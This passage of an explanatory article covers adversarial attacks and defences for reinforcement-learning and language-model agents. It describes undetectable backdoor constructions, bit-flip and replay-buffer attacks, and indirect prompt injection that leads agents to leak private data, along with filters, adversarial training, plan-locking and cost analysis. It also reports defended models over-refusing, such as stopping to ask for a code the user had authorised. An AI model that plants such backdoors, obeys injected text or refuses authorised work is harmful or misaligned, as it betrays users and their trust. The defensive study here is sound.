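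Perfect illusions are not always possible, so Franzmeyer and colleagues also trained attacks that allow a small divergence. These were much harder for automated detectors to spot than earlier attacks, and a small study suggested the same was true for people. But the divergence adds up across independent episodes, so 0.01 per episode becomes 10 over 1,000 episodes, which a well-designed test would usually detect.

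### Backdoors and how to disarm them

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors are practically impossible to find before the attacker presents the trigger. They study classifiers rather than reinforcement learning agents, and assume that a dishonest party trains the model for someone else.

Their first construction hides a digital signature check inside the model. The model behaves normally unless its input contains a valid signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. A tester who can only submit inputs and watch the outputs cannot efficiently find an input on which the original and sabotaged models differ. The proof assumes that nobody can forge the signatures, as does much of internet security.

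The second construction works even if the tester can read all the model's weights and training data. The saboteur follows the normal training procedure but tampers with the random numbers it uses. The proof covers only certain kinds of model, such as those that learn from random wave-like features of their input, and it assumes that a particular mathematical problem is hard to solve. It does not show that a backdoor can be hidden this way in every neural network.

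A defender may be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. In *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, Bharti and colleagues (2022) collect observations from an environment known to be free of triggers and work out which combinations of numbers normally vary. They then remove everything else from each new observation before passing it to the policy. Suppose a car's observations contain its position, its speed and a third number that is always 0 in normal driving. If a trigger sets the third number to 1, the defence changes it back to 0.

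Bharti and colleagues prove that the cleaned-up policy performs almost as well as the original policy does without triggers, given enough clean data. Leaving out constants, the number of clean interactions they need is

D ÷ [(1 − γ)⁴ × τ²]

where D is the number of values in an observation and τ is the return the designer is willing to lose. With 25 values, γ = 0.99 and τ = 1, this comes to 2.5 billion. The defence worked well in tests on two Atari games, but like any input filter it can also remove genuine information that the clean data did not include.

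The proof assumes that the trigger lies outside the normal range of variation. *Adversarial Backdoors in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Vyas, 2025) challenges this assumption with triggers made from things an agent could ordinarily see. Removing unusual parts of the observation leaves such a trigger intact. Vyas's alternative, Neural Watchdog, monitors activity inside the policy network. In a simple grid world, the best detector of this kind ranked a triggered observation as more suspicious than a normal one about 98% of the time.

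Vyas also presents attacks that need less control over training than earlier backdoors. One corrupts the software component that stores the agent's experience, and another edits the weights after training. A third flips bits in the computer's memory while the agent is running, so a certificate calculated before deployment would describe a policy no longer in use. In tests on small grid worlds and Atari games, the attacks evaded existing sanitisation defences, and the agents still performed well when no trigger was present.

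## Do defences for language-model agents carry the same costs?

Many current agents are language models that call tools. If a user asks for a summary of unread email, the model calls an email tool, reads the messages, and then calls another tool or writes an answer. Each tool call is an action, the returned text is an observation, and completing the user's task earns the reward. Developers usually train the model to imitate text first, then use reinforcement learning to make it better at carrying out tasks.

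The main attack surface is the text the agent reads while it works. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, distinguish direct prompt injection, where the user deliberately gives the model malicious input, from indirect prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in an email, web page or other source the model later retrieves. Current models do not perfectly separate instructions from data, so a sentence planted in an email can lead an agent to forward the user's private messages.

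### Measuring success

*RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) uses three measures. Task success without an attack is the share of clean episodes in which the agent does what the user asked. Task success under attack is the same share when the tool outputs contain injections. These two measures correspond to natural return and attacked return, respectively. The attack success rate is the share of attacked episodes in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

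Evaluations need to measure attack success separately from task completion, because an agent can complete a purchase and also leak a password. In tests reported in *CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), an undefended agent completed 61% of its tasks under attack, but only 40% without also carrying out the attacker's instruction. Measuring attack success alone is just as misleading, because an agent that never calls a tool is safe but can't do its work.

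Many of the tests below use *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark with 97 tasks and 629 security test cases set in office work, banking, travel and Slack. With so few tasks, one extra failure lowers task success by about one percentage point.

### Filters that discard text

A detector that scans tool outputs for injections can lower task success through false alarms, as the driving agent's detector did. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a detector called PIGuard reduced the success rate of a fixed attack on DeepSeek-v4-Pro from under 10% to zero. When there was no attack, it also reduced task success from 89.5% to 54.4%. *The Price of Safety* (2026) cites a similar loss for GPT-4o on AgentDojo, from 69.0% to 41.5%. It also notes that most papers on defending an agent's memory report only attack success.

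Correct alarms can also hurt the agent's performance. *PIPETTE* (2026) notes that detectors discard the whole flagged output, including data the task needs. If an attacker adds a sentence to an invoice, the agent loses the whole invoice. This explains the results for the detector PromptGuard 2 in the next table, which comes from tests by Dhouib and colleagues on a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. AgentDyn is a benchmark of longer tasks in which outside text may contain genuine instructions that the agent must follow. All figures are percentages.

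| Defence | AgentDojo, no attack | AgentDojo, under attack | AgentDojo, attack success | AgentDyn, no attack | AgentDyn, attack success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 84.5 | 64.0 | 39.5 | 61.7 | 53.4 |
| Repeating the user's request | 83.5 | 64.4 | 34.1 | 60.0 | 56.1 |
| Marking untrusted text | 80.4 | 55.8 | 43.9 | 61.7 | 54.6 |
| PromptGuard 2 | 84.5 | 42.9 | 16.1 | 60.0 | 37.9 |
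| SecAlign++ | 77.3 | 74.8 | 1.1 | 45.6 | 1.0 |
| RAISED | 83.5 | 80.5 | 1.0 | 60.0 | 1.6 |

PromptGuard 2 did not reduce task success on AgentDojo when there was no attack, but it lowered task success under attack by 21 points. Repeating the user's request after the untrusted text gave little protection, and it lowered Gemma's score from 57 to 33 on a separate test of tool calls without attacks.

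### Training the model to ignore injections

SecAlign++ trains the model to prefer responses that do the user's task over responses that follow an injected instruction. It almost eliminated successful attacks on Gemma, but task success without an attack fell by 7 points on AgentDojo and 16 on AgentDyn. Dhouib and colleagues suggest that tool outputs during training contain many instructions the model should ignore and few it should follow, so it learns to treat them all as untrustworthy. In one example, a user authorised a password change and told the agent to finish without further help. The undefended model fetched the verification code and made the change, while a defended model stopped and asked the user for the code.

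This over-refusal is similar to a false alarm, except that no separate detector raises it. It doesn't affect every task equally. SecAlign++ raised Gemma's score on a test of office work from 56 to 66, and it lowered none of the AgentDojo scores of another model, Nemotron.

RAISED tries to avoid the problem by having the model write and solve its own practice tasks, many of which require following genuine guidance from a tool. It then adds injections to the tool outputs and trains a copy of the model to give each possible next word the same probability as the original model did on the clean text, whether or not an injection is present.

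The training loss is a KL divergence, as in SA-PPO's smoothness penalty, but it compares the trained copy with the original model, which completed the tasks. An agent that learned to do nothing would therefore have a high loss. On AgentDojo, RAISED lost about one task where SecAlign++ lost seven. But the attacks in this test were fixed in advance, so the results are little evidence of how RAISED would perform against an attacker who adapts to it.

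Shi, Lin and colleagues describe similar training for Gemini 2.5. They used automated attacks to find injections that worked, generated safe responses that still completed the user's task, and fine-tuned the model on those responses, and they also used reinforcement learning. Across two scenarios and three adaptive attack methods, the attack success rate averaged 42% for Gemini 2.5, compared with 89% for Gemini 2.0.

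The Gemini researchers conclude that adversarial training need not noticeably harm a model's other abilities. The trained model scored 1,392 on a public leaderboard, matching other top models, but that score does not show how the same model would have done without the training. The two Gemini versions also differ in other ways, so the fall in attack success may not be due to the training alone.

A warning placed after the retrieved text, telling the model not to reveal private information, lowered the highest attack success rate on Gemini 2.5 from 95% to 6%. But the warning could also stop the agent from sending a passport number to an airline when the user wants it to.

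### Training against a learned attacker

In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) train an agent and an attacker together, as ATLA does. In their method, ARLAS, the attacker adds text to web pages while the agent tries to complete a task without leaking the user's private information. Both models first learn to imitate successful episodes from larger models. The agent then trains against every earlier version of the attacker so that it can still resist old attacks.

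With a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, task success rose from 38% to 56% without an attack and from 15% to 35% under the final attacker. Attack success fell from 55% to 34%. The defence seems to have improved task success without an attack, but imitation alone had already raised it to 50%.

A variant labelled "w/o AL", presumably meaning without adversarial learning, is a better comparison. It completed 59% of tasks when not under attack, but the final attacker succeeded against it 48% of the time. If that reading of the label is right, adversarial learning lowered ordinary task success by about three percentage points.

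Later methods also make it hard to separate the effect of the defence from that of the extra training. CoER raised task success without an attack from 77.9% to 80.5%, a gain not much larger than the variation between test runs. It reduced the success of an adaptive attacker from 41.3% to 0.2%, but attack success was still 25.8% before the final stage, when the agent imitated demonstrations by larger models. Those demonstrations may also have improved the agent's ordinary skills, which would hide any loss in performance from the defence. The attacker could revise its text during an episode, but the team did not retrain it against each defence.

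In *AgentSafeEvo*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) let the attacker write whole tasks, including the tools and what they return. After this training, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score rose from 22% to 48% on a test of multi-step tool use and stayed at 66% on a test of function calls. The team did not compare it with an agent trained on the same tasks without attacks. On a safety benchmark, attacks succeeded 14% of the time against one variant of the method and 18% against the full version, but the variant completed only 29% of a set of planning tasks, compared with 44% for the full version.

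These methods use different rewards, which affects how much an agent loses by refusing. Suppose an agent reads a suspicious page. If it continues, it completes the task safely with probability p; otherwise, the attack succeeds and the task fails. If it refuses, the attack and the task both fail.

| Method | Safe completion | Safe failure | Attack succeeds, task fails | Carrying on is better if |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
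| ARLAS | 1 | −1 | −1 | p is above 0 |
| CoER | 1 | −0.2 | −1 | p is above 0.4 |
| AgentSafeEvo | 2 | 0 | −2 | p is above 0.5 |

ARLAS penalises a refusal as heavily as a leak, so its agent gains nothing by giving up on a task, however dangerous the page is. CoER and AgentSafeEvo make stopping the better choice when the risk is high enough.

A learned attacker also adds computation here. Unlike ATLA, AgentSafeEvo updates the attacker and the agent from the same episodes, which reduces the interaction needed, but it has to run and train a second language model as the attacker. It also uses a third model, with 27 billion parameters, to judge whether each episode was safe and whether the agent completed the task.

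### Restricting what the agent can do

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) protects the agent without retraining its model. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) classes it as a "dual LLM" design, in which one model plans the work from the user's request and another reads untrusted text but cannot call tools. Software outside the models limits where data can go and enforces the plan, so an injection cannot add a new tool call.

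The drawback is similar to ignoring the roadside signal, because genuine text cannot change the plan either. An agent can plan in advance to read a bill and pay it, but not to do "whatever my landlord's email asks".

How much a defence reduces an agent's performance depends on the tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes CaMeL's loss of performance on AgentDojo as comparatively modest. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *Kairos*, found that agents whose defences fix the plan in advance completed almost no work on open-ended tasks.

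CaMeL also uses more tokens (words or parts of words). *CapLite* (2026) tested it on 15 small language models, where CaMeL used 93,700 tokens per episode, compared with 28,000 for an undefended agent. Only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, while 676 succeeded against Progent, which restricts tool use. However, Progent completed about 41% of tasks under attack, compared with about 27% for CaMeL.

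Restricting a language-model agent's tools is like removing actions from those available to a control agent. The agent cannot take a forbidden action, whether an attacker or the task calls for it. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), Progent, a defence that restricts tool calls, reduced attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%. Task success under attack also fell, from 47.5% to 20.8% on Slack tasks and from 56.3% to 28.5% on office tasks. The defended agent needed about 15 times as many model calls, because a language model wrote the restrictions and updated them after each tool call.

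Hempel and colleagues show that delaying the decision about whether to allow doubtful changes can avoid much of this loss. Their system, Kairos, runs the agent in an isolated virtual machine and checks every file change and network request that leaves it. When there was no attack, a strict version that refused anything its written policy did not clearly permit completed 42.7% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 82.7% for an undefended agent. The full version holds doubtful changes in a temporary copy while the agent continues. Another language model or a person then uses evidence from the agent's later actions to decide whether to release them.

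The full version of Kairos completed 85.1% of the tasks and reduced attack success from 47.0% to 2.7%. A driving agent cannot use this method for steering, because a car has to turn before anyone knows the outcome. Even in software, Kairos has to decide immediately if the agent needs the answer to a web request before it can continue.

### Developers' figures for browser agents

OpenAI has released an adversarially trained model for its Atlas browser agent and expects prompt injection to remain a long-term problem. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 in its browser extension against an adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts per environment and described even a 1% attack success rate as a "meaningful risk".

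The attack success rates in Anthropic's 2026 figures vary widely with the setting and the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports rates for an agent operating a graphical interface, taken from a system card (a developer's safety report on a model) published in February. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the rate without safeguards would reach 98% after 20 attempts, so some scenarios must be much harder to attack than others.

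The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on the newer Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, this result would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

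All these figures are attack success rates, so they do not show how much ordinary task success the safeguards cost.

### Why text is different from a sensor reading

The perturbation budget ε has no good equivalent for text. Deleting the word "not" can reverse an instruction, while rewriting a whole page may leave its meaning unchanged. The certificates from policy smoothing and bound propagation hold only for changes of limited size, so they do not carry over to prompt injection.

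Threat models for language-model agents instead specify which text the attacker can write. Dhouib and colleagues, for example, let the attacker add text to tool outputs but not change the user's request. Some guarantees are still possible. If the isolation and the monitor work as intended, Kairos guarantees that a change the monitor refuses never takes effect outside the virtual machine, even if an attacker fully controls the agent. It does not guarantee that the monitor will refuse every harmful change.

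The trusted request also gives the agent an advantage over a car with a compromised signal. When an injection only adds an unrelated instruction, the best action stays the same. This is the consistency assumption behind CAR-DQN, and it implies that a sufficiently good agent could resist the attack without losing performance.

The assumption fails when the user lets the text determine what the agent does. Suppose a user asks an agent to follow the payment instructions in a letter, and an attacker has changed the account number. If the agent cannot tell the altered letter from a genuine one, it must either follow both or refuse both. In *AutoDojo*'s banking tasks, attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 67% of the time when the request left the most to the agent and 14% when it specified everything. The user can avoid this dilemma by including the account number in the request,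 but then has to do more of the work.

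## How does a risk analysis decide whether a defence is worth its cost?

A risk analysis estimates the harm a defence would prevent and weighs it against the performance the agent would lose. The same defence can be worthwhile for one agent but not for another, depending on how often attackers strike and how much harm they do.

Vassilev and colleagues define risk by how much an event threatens a system and how severe the outcome would be. They chose not to address how organisations should decide what to build or use, and they don't recommend an acceptable level of risk because that level depends so much on the application. The procedure below is therefore one reasonable way to organise the decision, and it uses the car at the roadside signal as an example.

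1. Decide what to protect. For the car, this includes its passengers, anyone on the road ahead and the time the trip takes.
2. Write down the threat model. Here the attacker can swap the two signals but cannot touch the brakes or the training data.
3. Estimate how likely each attack is, as a range if the evidence is thin.
4. Estimate the harm from each attack, including any harm that the reward function leaves out.
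5. List the candidate defences, including those that leave the policy alone, such as a better-protected signal.
6. Measure each defence's performance cost, and add any spending on equipment and staff.
7. Estimate the residual risk, which is the expected harm that remains with the defence in place.
8. Choose a defence, or none, and record the assumptions behind the choice.
9. Review the decision when new attacks appear or when the agent's task or surroundings change.

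### The break-even attack probability

Let q be the share of trips on which someone attacks. Write L for the natural return that the defence gives up and G for the attacked return that it gains. The defence costs L on each trip without an attack and earns G on each trip with one, so it raises the average return if

q × G > (1 − q) × L

which is the same as

q > L ÷ (L + G)

In the signal example, a car that ignores the signal loses 5 points without an attack and gains 9 under attack. The break-even probability of attack is 5 ÷ (5 + 9), or about 36%. An estimate that the attack rate is between 1% and 10% is very imprecise, but it is enough to decide against ignoring the signal, because the whole range lies below 36%.

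The formula assumes that every attack uses the route the defence protects. Suppose half of all attacks use another route and leave both cars at −5. The average gain falls to 4.5, and the break-even probability rises to 5 ÷ (5 + 4.5), or about 53%.

At an attack rate of 40%, the undefended car would lose an average of 0.4 × 14 = 5.6 points per trip to attacks. The defended car loses 9 points on the half of attacks that use the other route, so its residual risk is 0.4 × 0.5 × 9 = 1.8 points per trip. The defence removes about two thirds of the expected loss from attacks, but it is not worth using because the car gives up 5 points per trip to save 3.8.

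Spending on training, equipment or staff raises the break-even probability further. If that spending is equivalent to c points per trip, the probability becomes (L + c) ÷ (L + G). When c = 1 and every attack is on the signal, this is 6 ÷ 14, or about 43%.

The result is only as reliable as the measured attacked return. On HalfCheetah, Liang and colleagues' figures for WocaR-RL give a break-even probability of about 18%. It rises to about 66% if only the defended agent's attacked return is replaced, using the −89 that Andam and colleagues measured. This comparison is rough because Andam and colleagues' attackers might also have reduced the undefended agent's return further, which would lower the break-even probability again.

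### When the harm is larger than the lost reward

The −50 for a crash is a number that a designer chose for training. Suppose the injuries and damage are really worth 5,000 points. The value of each policy, per trip, is then very different:

| Policy | No attack | Signals swapped | Break-even against obeying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obeys the signal | 9 | −500 | |
| Always goes | −491 | −491 | 98% |
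| Always waits | 0 | 0 | 1.8% |

Always going had the best worst-case result when the penalty for a crash was 50 points. It is now worse than waiting in both conditions, because it drives into a blocked road on one trip in ten even when nobody attacks. Always waiting gives up the whole 9 points, but it is now worthwhile if attackers strike on more than about 1.8% of trips, compared with 64% when the penalty was 50 points.

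A larger harm strengthens the case for defences that prevent it, but these may not be the ones that make the agent hardest to manipulate. A designer who relies on a benchmark's return under attack without examining the reward function can choose the wrong defence.

### Why average return is not enough

The break-even formula counts small losses on many trips the same as a disaster on one trip if the total loss is the same. Suppose an undefended car earns 100 on 98 of every 100 trips and loses 400 on each of the other two, when it crashes. A defended car earns 88 on every trip.

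| Measure | Undefended | Defended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average return | 90 | 88 |
| Average of the middle half of trips | 100 | 88 |
| Fifth-worst trip in 100 (5th percentile) | 100 | 88 |
| Worst trip in 100 (1st percentile) | −400 | 88 |
| Average of the worst five trips (CVaR at 5%) | −100 | 88 |
| Crashes per 100 trips | 2 | 0 |

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return over the worst share α of episodes. At α = 5%, those episodes are the two crashes and three ordinary trips, so CVaR is (−400 − 400 + 100 + 100 + 100) ÷ 5 = −100. A percentile return is the outcome at a single rank, so the 5th percentile here is 100, the return of an ordinary trip, and doesn't reflect either crash.

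The choice of α affects how much a rare crash lowers CVaR. If the car crashed once in 1,000 trips instead, its CVaR at 5% would be 90, barely below the 100 it earns on an ordinary trip. A smaller α gives the crash more weight but needs more data, since the worst 1% of 600 test episodes is only six episodes.

Andam and colleagues report averages of the middle half of their results. These averages make it easier to compare training methods whose results vary a lot, but they leave out the episodes that matter most in a risk analysis.

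Return can also hide safety violations, because a car may offset the penalty for a crash by driving faster on other trips. A designer can set a separate limit, such as one crash in 10,000 trips, and reject any policy that exceeds it. Showing with 95% confidence that a policy meets this limit takes about 30,000 trips without a crash, and the result applies only to the conditions and attacks tested.

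### Attackers who choose their targets

An attacker may look for agents that an attack would harm badly, so the likelihood of an attack, unlike that of a random fault, depends partly on the defence.

Suppose the attacker knows how the car behaves, gains as many points as the car loses, and gives up some number of points to tamper with a signal. The designer does not know this number and treats every value from 0 to 40 as equally likely. Swapping the signals makes an obedient car lose 14 points, so the attacker tampers if it means giving up fewer than 14 points, which has a probability of 14 ÷ 40 = 35%.

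| Probability of going on "blocked" | Natural return | Loss from an attack | Chance of an attack | Expected return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (obeys the signal) | 9 | 14 | 35% | 4.1 |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 7 | 17.5% | 5.3 |
| 1 (ignores the signal) | 4 | 0 | 0% | 4 |

If the attack rate were fixed at 35%, all three policies would earn between 4 and 4.1, so the designer would have little reason to prefer one. When the attacker responds to the car's policy, the middle policy is clearly better because it makes an attack less damaging and so less likely.

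Deterrence may also send attackers elsewhere. If every attacker who gives up on the signal switches to another route that leaves the car at −5, ignoring the signal gains nothing under attack, and the defence never makes up for what it loses. Vassilev and colleagues see a similar deterrent benefit in adversarial testing before release, which can make an attack take more effort than would-be attackers can or will put in.

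Adversarial risk analysis, which Rios Insua, Rios and Banks set out in 2009, uses this reasoning to forecast the attacker's actions. The defender expresses her uncertainty about the attacker's goals and beliefs as probabilities. A program then draws one possible attacker at a time, works out that attacker's best action and counts how often each action comes up, as *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (2020) describes. In the example, about 3,500 of 10,000 randomly drawn tampering costs would be below 14.

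*Reinforcement Learning under Threats* (2018) applies the idea to sequences of decisions through the threatened Markov decision process, which adds the opponent's actions to the ordinary model. The agent learns a value Q(s, a, b) for each combination of state s, its own action a and the opponent's action b. After each step, it moves its estimate towards

R(s, a, b) + γ × max over a′ of Σ p(b′ | s′) × Q(s′, a′, b′)

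where the sum runs over the opponent's possible next actions b′, and p(b′ | s′) is the agent's own forecast of them. An older method, minimax-Q, plans for the most damaging b′ instead of an average. If the car expects an attack on 20% of trips, averaging values obedience at 0.8 × 9 − 0.2 × 5 = 6.2, so it obeys the signal. Planning for the worst would make it ignore the signal and settle for 4.

Ordinary Q-learning treats the opponent as part of the environment. *Adversarial Machine Learning: Bayesian Perspectives* (2020) explains that the environment then seems to change as the opponent adapts, so the agent learns a poor policy. *Opponent Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up with more theory and experiments, concludes that an agent benefits from taking its opponents into account.

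The forecast p can come from level-k thinking, in which a level-0 attacker ignores the car's policy, a level-1 car plans against that attacker, a level-2 attacker plans against that car, and so on. A car that expects the attacker to swap every signal would do the opposite of what each signal shows, but this is better than going at every signal only if the car is more than 64% sure of the swap.

The chain of "I think that he thinks" reasoning has no natural end. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* recommends stopping when the defender has no information about the next level, and giving that level probabilities that favour no answer. This prevents false precision, although the result still depends on how the defender described the attacker at the lower levels.

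An agent can also learn the forecast from experience. In *Adapting Value Iteration with Adversarial Risk Analysis for Secure Reinforcement Learning*, Ružejnikov has the agent count the opponent's past actions and plan with the resulting probabilities. He tests this in the Coin Game, a simple two-player game. The counts start from a Dirichlet prior, which works like a set of imaginary observations. If the car starts with ten imaginary trips, one of them with an attack, it first estimates the chance of an attack at 10%. Three attacks in ten real trips then raise the estimate to 4 ÷ 20 = 20%.

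An attacker could exploit the count by waiting. After 90 trips without an attack, the car's estimate falls to 1%. If the attacker then swaps every signal, the estimate takes 55 trips to pass 36%, the point at which the car stops obeying the signal. This is true even if the car can tell after each trip whether the signal was false. Giving recent trips more weight would shorten the delay but make the estimate less steady.

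### The price of pessimism

A designer who cannot predict which attacker a system will face may prefer to assume the strongest one. Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis (2024), in *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense*, tested how much worse a program defends a computer network when its designer makes this assumption.

The simulated network had 50 computers. A ransomware attacker won by controlling more than 80% of them, and the defender won by removing the attacker or holding out until the episode ended, apparently after 500 steps. Both sides learned at the same time with separate copies of PPO. The defender gained 5,000 points for a win and lost up to 100 for a defeat, before deductions for its actions.

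The defender had to work from unreliable alerts. If μ is the probability that an attacker is present, p the chance of detecting one at a given step and q the chance of a false alert, then

chance of an alert = (1 − μ) × q + μ × (p + q − p × q)

With μ = 10%, p = 30% and q = 20%, the chance of an alert is 22.4%, and an attacker is present in only about one in five alerts. Someone who overestimates the attacker's strength will tend to react to too many false alarms.

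Galinkin and colleagues trained one defender against an "optimistic" attacker, who saw only the computers it controlled and their neighbours, and another against a "pessimistic" attacker, who saw everything the defender saw. Each defender trained for 3,000 episodes, and the team then ran 500 test episodes in each setting. The defender trained against the optimistic attacker did significantly better on average across both settings. Training the other defender for up to 10,000 episodes made its results worse.

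The two defenders chose different actions across all the tests:

| Action | Cost | Optimistic defender | Pessimistic defender |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 0 | 1.4% | 0% |
| Scan for intruders | 0.5 | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| Make a computer slightly harder to attack | 1.5 | 20.7% | 16.1% |
| Make a computer almost immune to basic attacks | 4 | 41.3% | 38.8% |
| Restore a computer to its original state | 6 | 33.4% | 41.9% |

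Based on these shares, each action reduced the pessimistic defender's reward by an average of 4.32 points and the optimistic defender's by 3.98. Over 500 steps, the difference comes to about 170 points, which is small compared with the 5,100 points between a win and a full loss. Excessive repairs can therefore explain only a little of any large gap in reward, and how often each defender won must matter far more.

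Galinkin and colleagues suggest that the pessimistic defender got stuck on a poor strategy. Its scores against the attacker it trained with clustered just below zero, as if it had learned to keep its losses small and stopped looking for a way to win. Li and colleagues give a similar explanation for the low returns of their simulated robots after training against the strongest attacker.

If so, the experiment measures the performance lost to a failed search as well as to pessimism. A defender whose worst case is the best possible could not do worse than a rival when each faces its strongest attack. The test also seems to have favoured the optimistic defender, since the fully informed attacker had trained against the pessimistic one. Had it trained against the optimistic defender, it might have found weaknesses that it missed.

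In a further test, attackers could not train fully against the defender they would face. Instead, they combined behaviours learned against several kinds of defender and changed the combination when they detected a response. The pessimistic defender did slightly better than the other defender against the fully informed attacker, but significantly worse against the attacker with limited knowledge. Both defenders did well against a scripted attacker that neither had encountered in training.

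The result supports modelling what attackers are likely to know, as Galinkin and colleagues recommend. It is weaker evidence against preparing for the worst when one successful attack would be catastrophic, because the simulation penalised a loss by at most 100 but rewarded a win with 5,000.

### What official documents ask for

In *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* (2021), ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, recommends a risk analysis that covers the attacker's motives, the sensitivity of the data, where the system runs, the model's design and how developers share it. ENISA says protections should be proportionate to the threat to the particular application. It warns that there is "no silver bullet", that adaptive attackers may get past some defences, and that security often reduces performance. It also advises checking regularly for new attacks and documenting assumptions about how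 people will use the model.

The AI Risk Management Framework, published by the US standards institute NIST in January 2023, lists qualities of a trustworthy system, including safety, security, privacy, fairness and explainability. Vassilev states in slides on these qualities that maximising all of them at once is impossible, and gives the trade-off between accuracy and robustness as an example. The 2025 taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues says only that it "may not be possible". The evidence from reinforcement learning fits this later wording better, since some defended agents have lost little or no natural return.

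Vassilev and colleagues suggest plotting natural performance against robustness for every candidate and dropping any that another candidate beats on one measure and at least matches on the other. With a crash penalty of 50 points, this rules out always waiting, because always going earns more both with and without an attack. To choose between going and obeying, the designer still needs to know how often attacks happen and how much harm they do. NIST's guidance is voluntary. Vassilev and colleagues say mathematical verification is so expensive that other fields use it mainly where regulations require it.

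Article 15 of the EU AI Act is binding for systems that the Act classes as high-risk, but it leaves the method open. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires these systems to resist unauthorised attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance, with protections "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". Where appropriate, the protections must address poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. The article sets no perturbation budget or minimum return under attack, so a provider has to justify its own.

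These duties do not apply yet. High-risk systems in the Act's Annex III categories originally had to comply from 2 August 2026, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027. For high-risk systems embedded in products or serving as their safety components, the law firm VdA gives 2 August 2028. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which the EU published on 24 July 2026, changed the dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

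*Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes interpreting the Act's idea of acceptable residual risk using an established safety rule, that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". In British safety law, this rule can require a precaution whose cost exceeds its expected benefit, unless the cost is grossly disproportionate. If a regulator gave prevented harm three times the weight, the break-even probability for ignoring the signal would fall from 36% to 5 ÷ (5 + 27), or about 16%. The factor of three is only an illustration, but the result can depend heavily on this weight, which experiments can't determine.

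### Measures outside the model

An organisation can often reduce the risk without changing the agent's policy. The version of Article 15 on artificialintelligenceact.eu allows for this by listing backup and fail-safe plans among the ways to make a system robust. ENISA also recommends combining controls specific to machine learning with ordinary security controls, such as restricting who can change the model, protecting training data from tampering and keeping backups.

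The signal example gives a sense of the possible savings. The figures below are hypothetical and return to a crash penalty of 50.

| Measure | Natural return | Return when an attacker swaps the signals | Break-even attack probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignore the signal and always go | 4 | 4 | 36% |
| Check a digital signature on each signal | 8.95 | 4 | 0.6% |
| Use the car's own radar instead | 8.66 | 8.66 | 2.4% |
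| Ask a remote operator every time | 7.2 | 7.2 | 13% |

In the second row, the car obeys signals with a valid signature and ignores the rest. If 1% of genuine signals fail the check, its natural return is 0.99 × 9 + 0.01 × 4 = 8.95. Equipment that reduces the return by half a point per trip would raise the break-even probability from 0.6% to about 6%, still far below 36%. If the penalty for a crash were 5,000 points, the car should wait after a failed check instead of going.

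A signature proves who sent a signal and that nobody altered it on the way. It gives no protection if the attacker controls the sender or steals the secret key. An attacker could also record a genuine "clear" message and replay it later, so each signed message needs a timestamp or serial number. Blocking the messages would still reduce the car's return to 4.

The radar in the third row detects 95% of blocked roads and wrongly reports a blockage on 1% of clear ones. It performs almost as well as the signal, and a false signal cannot affect it. An attacker might still interfere with the radar. Feeding several sensors into one network does not automatically solve this problem, since Vassilev and colleagues report that false data from one kind of input can compromise such models even when the other inputs are accurate. The designer has to build and test a rule for what the car does when its sensors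 disagree.

The remote operator in the last row is always right but slow, which lowers the reward for a clear road from 10 to 8. Calling the operator only after an alarm would lose less reward, but then the defence depends on the car detecting the attack. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 300 metres if the operator takes ten seconds to respond, so manual fallback works only if the car can first slow down or stop safely.

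A defence with small drawbacks can make one with larger drawbacks unnecessary. Once the car checks signatures, it scores 4 points when an attacker swaps the signals. Retraining it to ignore every signal would not raise its score under that attack and would lower it by 4.95 points on every other trip.
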